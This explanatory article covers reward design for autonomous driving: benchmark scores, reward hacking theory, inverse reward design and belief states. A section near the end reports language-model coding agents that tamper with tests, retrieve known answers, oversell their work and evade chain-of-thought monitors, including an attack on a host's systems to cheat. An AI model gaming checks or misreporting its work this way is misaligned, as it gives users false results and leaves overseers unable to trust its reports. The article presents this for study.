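None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. To require driving as safe as the sober teenager's, a designer would have to make one crash outweigh 7,500 completed trips of 10 km.

A car trained with K = 50 still loses points for every crash and will try to avoid them, so it will not necessarily crash every 50 km. K matters when safety conflicts with progress, because one more crash raises the total reward if it allows more than 50 extra kilometres of driving.

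Very large penalties for crashing can prevent a car from learning to drive. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, so staying parked may score better than driving, and the car may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

They also suggest stating every outcome in money, so that the designer does not have to invent the trade-offs between them. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If the designer values a kilometre of travel at $1, a figure that still has to be justified, the goal accepts one death for every 11.6 million km travelled.

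### Checking a driving reward from 2026

Many recent planners train on a benchmark score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). It comes from NAVSIM, which simulates a car following a four-second plan while the surrounding traffic replays a recording. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

*PlanWAM* (2026) explains the parts. NC covers collisions that are the car's fault, and DAC checks that the car stays in the drivable area. TTC detects an imminent collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C penalizes harsh acceleration and turning. Each part runs from 0 to 1.

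This score passes the parked-or-crashed check because a parked car scores higher than one that crashes. A car that stays stationary when the benchmark's reference planner would have driven on loses only the progress points and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that hits another road user through its own fault scores 0, and one that hits a static object has its score halved, to at most 0.5.

NAVSIM's score does much worse on the risk check. It gives 0 for a crash, 7/12 for staying put and 1 for a perfect plan. Suppose a planner must choose between going and staying put, and can't predict whether the car ahead will pull away. Going and staying put have the same expected score when the chance of success is p = 7/12, so the planner maximises its expected score by going whenever the chance of a crash is below about 42 per cent. At 50 km/h, a four-second plan covers 56 metres, and the conversion gives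 about 106 metres per collision. On this check, the score is no stricter than the rewards from 2017 to 2020. In practice, planners can predict many collisions, and the score strongly favours avoiding them. The score also began as a way to compare plans, and getting the trade-off between progress and crashes right matters less for a benchmark than for a reward.

PDMS also has no term for school buses. A car that passes a signalling bus without hitting anyone can score 1, while one that waits scores 7/12 if the reference planner would have driven on. Zhu and colleagues tested another omission, the lack of a penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road. They shifted planned trajectories sideways into the oncoming lane without changing their speeds, and compared 42 matched pairs. The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean difference in score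 was only about 0.00002.

The second version of the score, described in *FlowR2A* (2026), adds points for lane keeping and can drop to zero if the car drives in the wrong direction or disobeys a traffic light. Staying put now earns up to 11/16, so the acceptable chance of a crash falls to 5 in 16. The new version still has no school-bus term. It also gives the car full marks on any part where the human driver in the recording scored zero. This is sensible if the human had to cross a line to get around a broken-down lorry, but it also excuses the car when the human broke the rule without good reason.

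Other recent rewards add to PDMS or replace parts of it:

- *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) adds points for ending the plan near the recorded endpoint. It trains a driving VLA, a model that takes camera images, writes out reasoning and outputs a path.
- *RAPiD* (2026) uses a related score with extra penalties for speeding and for following too closely. It trains a second network on this score to choose between possible plans.
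- *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a plan is legal and follows the route command, and adds these judgements to PDMS.
- *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) starts with PDMS and later switches to endpoint and safety terms. Its safety condition requires only that NC and DAC be above zero. Under NAVSIM's scoring, a plan that hits a static object has an NC of 0.5, so it can still pass.

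Some researchers still write rewards in the older style. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance travelled and speed, and penalises crashing and distance from the lane centre. The lane-centre term is shaping, and the speed term largely counts distance travelled twice, because speed added up over equal time steps gives distance.

### Tuning by trial and error

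Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it, changed the reward and tried again. Researchers outside driving use the same method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way.

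The reward may come to suit only one learning algorithm, one set of roads or one length of training. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. They compared 5,196 reward functions under different settings of the same learning algorithm. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking almost completely, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings.

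They then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this world. The reward needed only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53 per cent of the people wrote one whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked when the food and water were in opposite corners.

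Most participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number that seemed about right. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step while starving. The participant had judged each situation separately, but the agent maximises the sum of the rewards over all steps. The reward function from the short drive has the same flaw, since a long enough wait behind the bus is penalised more than passing it.

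Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward the participant had discarded did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test, since participants were trying to do well with the algorithm they had picked. The invalid rewards are stronger evidence of a problem.

Knox and colleagues consider trial and error reasonable when a designer is tuning shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, or changing the true reward after realising that it misdescribes the task.

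Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several rewards as code, trains a policy on each, and revises the best one. Before training, at least one of these systems checks whether each candidate reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures, an automated preference check that reduces the number of training runs.

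But the search can only be as good as the score that guides it. In the study, nine policies for walking or crawling robots earned over 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the two human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A hand-written script that made a robot hop along facing backwards scored about as well. Two raters are very few, but the script's score shows the fault in the benchmark even without their judgements.

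### Measuring agreement with people

Comparing pairs of drives by hand gives a list of agreements and disagreements. Muslimani and colleagues turn the list into a single number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It can be computed without a "correct" reward to compare against, and safe shaping does not change it.

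In one of their examples, arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected score of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A sensible person would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and differ on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

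If the designer leaves the gamble out, three pairs remain, the two agree on all of them, and σ = 1, even though the reward function is as dangerous as before. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about a 10 per cent chance of a crash lowers it only as much as one about a slightly jerky stop.

The measure seems to help designers. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water world, and they picked one that worked 41 per cent more often when they saw the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent if not. The size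 of the benefit is very uncertain, because the group without the coefficient had only five people and its figures are consistent with one reward that worked perfectly and four that failed completely.

Designers who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't see it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a computer learn the reward from people's preferences, using a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can optimise.

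Collecting preferences usually means showing people real or simulated drives, including bad ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that avoids this. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they list measurable features, such as average speed and distance to the car in front. The system then constructs hypothetical drives by choosing a total for each feature, and collects preferences between pairs of drives that differ in at most two features. It selects pairs whose ranking is still uncertain and fits the feature weights to the preferences.

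Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on insulin dosing, pandemic rules and a fleet of automated cars on a highway, using hidden rewards that the system had to recover. With a realistic written description and a language model giving the preferences, the system reached a coefficient of 0.85 on one insulin task. A language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description reached 0.27. On the highway, the system scored 0.95 when the hidden reward was simply average speed, but close to zero when it balanced speed against safe distances, the kind of trade-off that matters most in driving. A much more detailed description raised the second score only to 0.20. They have not yet tested whether people can give sensible answers about invented drives, some of which may be physically impossible.

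### What the checks miss

All these checks depend on somebody thinking of the right drives to compare, and the drives that reveal a fault may look harmless. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for road scenes that would expose a faulty reward. One scene it found was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, where the reward led the automated car to crash. The search worked better than picking the scenes that looked hardest.

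The checks also don't test whether the measurements are accurate. A reward function can rank waiting above passing, require an excellent safety record and match people's preferences on every pair, but still fail because the bus detector reads a flashing lamp as "off" between flashes. And the checks need a human ranking to compare against, which is hard to supply when people in different regions want different things from a car.

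The checks also cannot predict what a car will learn, since goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is flawless. The measured effect of training can also depend on how the simulator turns plans into movement. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive, one trained only by imitation and the other trained by imitation and then on PDMS. The further training raised the score by 0.218 when a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, but lowered it by 0.236 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

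## Training on an incomplete goal

Even a reward function that passes every check will leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, because both require turning an intention into terms that can guide someone or something else. Designers can respond to the gaps either by training the car to maximise the reward as written and trying to limit the damage, or by having the car treat the written reward as evidence of what they meant.

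### Why omissions get worse with training

Suppose children have just got off a school bus and are standing on the kerb. The bus's signal is off, so the car may go. The designers penalised time and collisions but forgot to penalise passing children at speed. The car takes 7.2 seconds to drive the 20 metres alongside the children at 10 km/h, and 1.8 seconds at 40 km/h. With a penalty of 1 point per second, the faster pass scores 5.4 points higher.

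During training, the car tries slightly different speeds on different drives, and the learning algorithm makes the actions from higher-scoring drives more likely. Faster passes score higher, so the car's usual speed rises until some other term, such as the collision penalty, outweighs the time saved. The designers never wanted the car to speed past children, but caution takes time, and their reward function counts time but not caution. A well-trained car will give up any feature the reward omits if doing so gains something the reward counts.

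This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Among ordinary drivers, a short journey time may be a fair sign of competence. But a car trained to minimise journey time will also find ways to save time that a competent driver would reject.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The machine's objective, called a *proxy*, includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. In the paper's example of a system that recommends content, the person's utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and quality of engagement. The table uses invented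 starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps the person at first, and someone who checked it midway would see both totals rising. By the end, the person is worse off than if nobody had switched the system on.

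Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also proved that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being can't go below zero, so the loss is small.

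The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises without limit and that nobody corrects it. A car's training ends at some point and its motor has a top speed, so the theorem does not imply unlimited harm from a car. But it holds for any number of omissions, so it still applies if a designer adds ten more terms to the reward and misses an important one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two remedies. In the first, the machine leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do without a list of those attributes. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person can revise the proxy. Wiener set the same condition in his 1960 warning that people must be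 able to step in before the machine's action is complete.

### Proxies that are safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea an exact definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

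J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and *unhackable* if there are none. With an unhackable proxy, a policy that improves on the proxy can never be worse in truth.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be unhackable or hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

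This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Policies that act at random make things much harder. Suppose a car can wait for a signalling school bus, creep past it or speed past it, and the proxy scores creeping and speeding the same.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| always wait | 10 | 10 |
| always creep past | 6 | 0 |
| always speed past | 0 | 0 |
| wait for one bus in ten at random, speed past the rest | 1 | 1 |

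The proxy never reverses the true ranking among the first three policies, but it ranks the fourth above creeping past, even though the fourth policy's true reward is much lower. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not change this. However, a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do.

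Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that training would never reach. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change but would score badly on washing dishes. A hackable proxy could mislead training, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. This test is closer to what a car company needs to know, and it is possible to pass. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy,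 and proves that the best policy under the corrected proxy is no worse than the reference policy.

### Sudden changes as agents improve

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations (traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a video game) and trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards.

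In one traffic simulation, an automated car had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there, which can produce a higher average speed. For example, if 20 cars travelling at 30 metres per second must slow to 28 to let the automated car merge, all 21 cars then average 28. If the automated car stays on the ramp, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6.

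Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as agents became more capable, and for four of them the drop was abrupt. An engineer who tested progressively larger networks would have seen steady improvement until the car stopped merging. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the proxy, so a good correlation in early tests is only weakly reassuring.

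The experiment shows what can happen, but five cases in nine is weak evidence of how often it happens, because Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves. The insulin case also depends on treating a patient's costs as the true goal and health risk as the proxy, and many patients would reverse the two. More capable agents sometimes did better on the true goal too. In the video game, a proxy that rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible also raised the game score, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

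### Rewarding a step towards the goal

One kind of faulty reward function is very easy to write because it rewards something people value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that score useful steps as if they were the goal. Its example has three states, which fit a driverless taxi well.

- The taxi is idle and earns 0. In each time step, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting a passenger.
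- With a passenger on board, it loses 1 point per step. It can deliver the passenger or keep driving around.
- Delivering the passenger earns 20 points, and the taxi goes back to being idle.

Now suppose the designer thinks of a passenger on board as a good sign and gives it +1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average per step | Average under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| deliver each passenger | 0.19 | 0.21 |
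| never let the first passenger out | −1 | 1 |

The faulty reward still gives 20 times as much for a delivery as for a step with a passenger. But after each delivery the taxi waits about 100 steps for the next passenger, while a taxi that keeps its passenger collects the small reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues proved that in their example even a slight mixture of this kind produces the worst possible policy, if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards progress only once.

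Rewards learned from people's choices can have this fault even if no one writes it in. People shown two short clips tend to pick the one that seems headed for a better result, but the standard learning method assumes they add up the rewards within each clip. If people compare single steps and the learner has unlimited data, the learned reward for a state equals the total reward the person expects to follow from it, plus a constant.

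The proof covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues say other tasks should also be vulnerable if the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They cite an agent that earlier researchers trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward learned from people's judgements. The agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

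### Reward hacking in language-model agents

Companies train coding agents by giving them a software bug to fix and rewarding them if a hidden set of tests passes. The tests are a proxy for a correct repair. An agent can also pass them by finding the published fix in the project's history or by tampering with the tests.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported such behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, looked for suspiciously high scores and then read the runs by hand. The manual reading found many more attempts that had failed and so had not raised the score. In one test, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions, 80 per cent when they included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when they asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. Misunderstanding the request was evidently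 not the reason the agents hacked.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects later figures for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group.

| Agents | Work | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | tried to hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | software repairs in SWE-bench Pro | retrieved a known answer in 63% of successes |
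| coding agents in ordinary use | recorded sessions with users | severe overselling or evasion of monitoring in nearly 2% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because each has a different denominator and the 63 per cent relies on another AI model's judgements. The rate in ordinary use is far lower than on hard benchmarks, but it comes from real work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty. Gui had removed the answer from the environment, but nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of the searches that Gui counts, such as listing installed packages, could also be part of honest work.

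It is less clear whether better models hack more. According to Rogero, two studies found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third study found the opposite. But the methods have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and likewise concludes that training on internet-scale data has not removed the problem.

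Hacking also spoils the measurements developers rely on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

Developers can make the tests harder to exploit, which helps but cannot prevent every exploit. Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model then learns to hack when given permission, and is less likely to learn a general habit of breaking instructions. Rogero reports that the method works fairly well but has gaps, and that researchers do not fully understand why it works.

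Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so another approach is to have a second model read that reasoning and flag signs of hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested how well this works when the reward is wrong. They trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. The faulty rewards gave credit for exceeding a stated word limit, for favouring one company's answers over others that people had rated equally, and for code that passed some tests but failed others.

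The models trained on faulty rewards hacked 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for those trained on correct ones. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. The training had not rewarded it for hiding anything. The models' written reasoning mostly followed the prompt, although the reward favoured different behaviour.

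To address this, Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from the first training run and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, with this description in half of the prompts. The monitor now caught 85 per cent of hacks, because the reasoning mentioned the real reward. One model's reasoning included "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still hacked 79 per cent of the time, so the method makes a bad reward easier to notice but does not fix it. The method also caused false alarms about some correctly trained models.

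### Treating the written goal as evidence

The alternative is for the agent to doubt its own reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The written reward is therefore good evidence about those situations and very little evidence about any others. Their robot knows which situations the designer had in mind, and works backwards from the written reward to the rewards the designer might have meant:

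P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return that a robot following the written reward would earn in the training situations. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Take a designer who tests a robot on a map with dirt and grass. Each step costs 1 point. Going round the grass takes 2 extra steps, and the direct route crosses 3 squares of grass. The robot considers two hypotheses about grass: either each square really costs 2 points, or grass is harmless. The designer has written a penalty for grass. With β = 1, the calculation is:

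- If grass matters, going round costs 2 and crossing costs 6. The chance that the designer writes the penalty is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) = 0.98.
- If grass is harmless, going round costs 2 and crossing costs nothing extra. The chance is e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1) = 0.12.

If the robot began with even odds, it now believes that grass matters with probability 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 0.89.

The designer wrote no penalty for lava. But the training map has no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there with or without such a penalty. The designer was therefore equally likely to leave it out whether lava is deadly or harmless, with a probability of 0.5 in each case. The omission leaves the probability that lava is deadly unchanged at 0.5.

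Now the robot meets lava on a route that would save it 4 steps. A robot that takes the written reward literally walks in, because the reward for avoiding lava is zero. If deadly lava takes away 100 points, the doubtful robot expects to lose 50 and goes around it. But if the lava takes away only 6, the expected loss is 3, and a robot that averages over its hypotheses crosses the lava to save the 4 steps. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward it still considers plausible.

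In tests on small simulated maps with lava on 5 per cent of the squares, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took their reward literally. This held even when the designer had not given them a lava detector and they had only raw sensor readings. The method also helped when two sensors had always given matching readings in training but then gave conflicting readings about lava. The literal robot relied on the sensor named in its reward, while the robot using the method went to a target that both sensors identified.

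A car that used this method would handle a school bus with dead lamps quite well. If every bus in the designers' test drives had working lamps, the lack of a penalty for passing a dark bus is no evidence that passing it is safe, so a cautious car would stop. The jammed stop arm is harder because, if children were present at every extended arm in the test drives, the car can't tell whether the penalty was meant for the arm or for the children. It plans for the worst, so it assumes that the penalty applies and waits as long as the literal car. It needs more evidence, which it could most obviously get from a person.

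### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, the agent keeps getting evidence about its goal while it works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. One of the robot's actions is to ask a question, which is worthwhile when the answer is likely to change what it does next.

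Suppose the car behind the jammed arm assigns equal probability to two cases: the bus is empty and passing has a reward of +10, or children are about to cross and passing has a reward of −50. Passing has an expected reward of −20, and waiting has a reward of 0. Asking a remote operator subtracts 1 point. If the operator always knows the answer, the car passes only when the bus is empty, and asking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. This is the highest of the three, so the car asks without needing a separate rule to defer to people.

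For years, researchers could solve such games only in very small settings, because the robot has to plan over everything the person might want. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues made a large advance with *AssistanceZero*, which trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. They built an assistant that helps a player construct a house in the video game *Minecraft* without being told the design, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a study with real players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed. However, mistakes in *Minecraft* are much easier to correct than those a self-driving car could make near a school bus.

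### Objections to treating goals as evidence

Both methods depend on an accurate model of the person. If the operator is wrong 20 per cent of the time, asking about the jammed arm has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −2, so the car should wait. A car that models the operator as always right will ask anyway and follow the answer.

Inverse reward design has a similar weakness, because it assumes that designers make random errors and mostly get the training situations right. But many people in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water experiment made the same mistake. A robot that treats a systematic mistake as random noise will take it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that richer models of error could allow for such biases, though they had not built one.

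Judging one written reward also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer might have written, and each reward poses a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a shortcut, in which the robot reasons as if it had watched the designer demonstrate the training behaviour β times. Even this requires solving the planning problem in full, which is practical on a small grid but not in city traffic.

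Designers can get part of the benefit with less work by separating facts from preferences. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that, under certain conditions, it is better to train a system to predict accurately and account for how bad each kind of mistake is afterwards. For example, a network could estimate the probability that children are near a bus. If passing children is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 50), about 2 per cent. If the designers later revise that ratio, they can change the threshold without retraining the network. Gans's result assumes that whoever sets the threshold does so correctly, and it does not help with a bad outcome that nobody thought of.

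Caution also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and a car that stops for anything new will block the road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve most of this problem, but someone must again be available to answer.

The most basic difficulty is choosing the prior, meaning the set of possible rewards and how likely each one is before the robot sees any evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the robot has a prior and can update it approximately. But a robot cannot learn a reward that is not in the set, however much evidence it sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they note that if the features were the map's colours, probably no such sum would express the true goal. Their results were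 noticeably worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target, which left the robot with much less to be uncertain about.

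## Representing the situation the agent is in

To follow a rule about school buses that are loading, a car must represent whether the bus ahead is loading. Designers can make this possible in three ways. They can give the car the context as a label, such as the name of the state it is driving in. They can treat the context as a hidden fact that the car must infer from its sensors. Or they can train a neural network on varied drives and let it learn whatever distinctions help it score well, without anyone naming the contexts.

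### Context as a label

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined a model with four parts, (C, S, A, M):

- C is the set of contexts.
- S and A are the states and actions, which are the same in every context.
- M gives each context c its own Markov decision process, M(c), with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states.

The context stays fixed for a whole run. Hallak and colleagues had in mind a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. For a car, the context could be the state whose law applies. New York, unlike New Jersey, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading on the other side of a median. The road and the possible manoeuvres are the same in both states, and only the rewards differ.

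If the car can observe the context, its designers can add it to the state. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) notes that the result is an ordinary Markov decision process. Hallak and colleagues prefer to keep a fixed context separate because the car never moves between contexts during a run, so adding the context to the state produces one large process made of disconnected pieces. If there are only a few observable contexts, designers can learn one model for each.

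### One reward function or many

Because people's wishes differ between regions, Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could write a separate reward function for each region, or a single "monolithic" one that takes the region as an input. The two options are mathematically equivalent, because a function R(s, a, c) is a collection of functions, one for each context c.

The practical differences are larger. With a separate function for each region, a lawyer in New York can check that state's function without reading the others, and an engineer can change it without affecting New Jersey. But most of good driving is the same everywhere, so an engineer who finds a mistake in the collision penalty has to correct it in all 54 functions. A single function keeps the shared terms in one place, and a policy trained on it can learn from drives in every region and perhaps cope with a new one. A reasonable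 compromise is to write the shared terms once and keep a short table of local differences.

Whichever they choose, the policy has to receive the context too. Suppose the penalty for slowly passing a bus across a median is 50 points in New York and zero in New Jersey, and the penalty for stopping is 10 points in both. A policy that receives the car's location will stop in New York and pass in New Jersey. A policy that doesn't receive it has to do the same thing in both states, and the best choice depends on where it was trained.

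| Share of training drives in New York | Average cost of passing | Average cost of stopping | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 10 | stop in both states |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | pass in both states |

In the second row, the car breaks New York law at every such bus, although its reward function states the law correctly.

### Context as a hidden fact

The car can use a map to determine which state it is in, but not whether a bus is loading. That fact can also change during a drive, which the contextual model does not allow. In the more general *partially observable Markov decision process*, the agent cannot see the full state, and hidden facts can change at any step. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a standard source on this model. Instead of a known state, the agent works with a *belief state*, which Rodriguez,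 Parr and Koller define as a probability distribution over the underlying states.

Take the simplest case, in which the bus is either loading with its signal on or not loading with its signal off. Suppose that 5 per cent of the buses a car meets are loading. Its detector catches 95 per cent of active signals and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of buses whose signals are off. By Bayes' rule, after a detection,

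P(loading | detection) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.0475 / 0.0665 ≈ 0.71

At the same rates, 500 of 10,000 buses are loading, and the detector catches 475 of them and misses 25. It also raises a false alarm on 190 of the 9,500 that are not loading. So 475 of the 665 detections are correct, or 71 per cent. Of the 9,335 buses with no detection, 25 are loading, or about 0.3 per cent.

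A 95 per cent detector therefore gives only a 71 per cent probability that a bus is loading, because loading buses are rare. How rare they are depends on the context. On a residential street at eight in the morning, half the school buses might be loading.

| Prior | After a detection | After no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

With the higher prior, one bus in twenty is loading even when the detector finds nothing. Whether the car should stop at that probability depends on a threshold, which is part of the decision about when to change policy.

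The car repeats the calculation with each new observation o. If b(s) is its present belief in state s and a is its latest action, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum accounts for changes in the situation, since a bus that was not loading a second ago may have started loading. The first factor then weights each possibility by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true.

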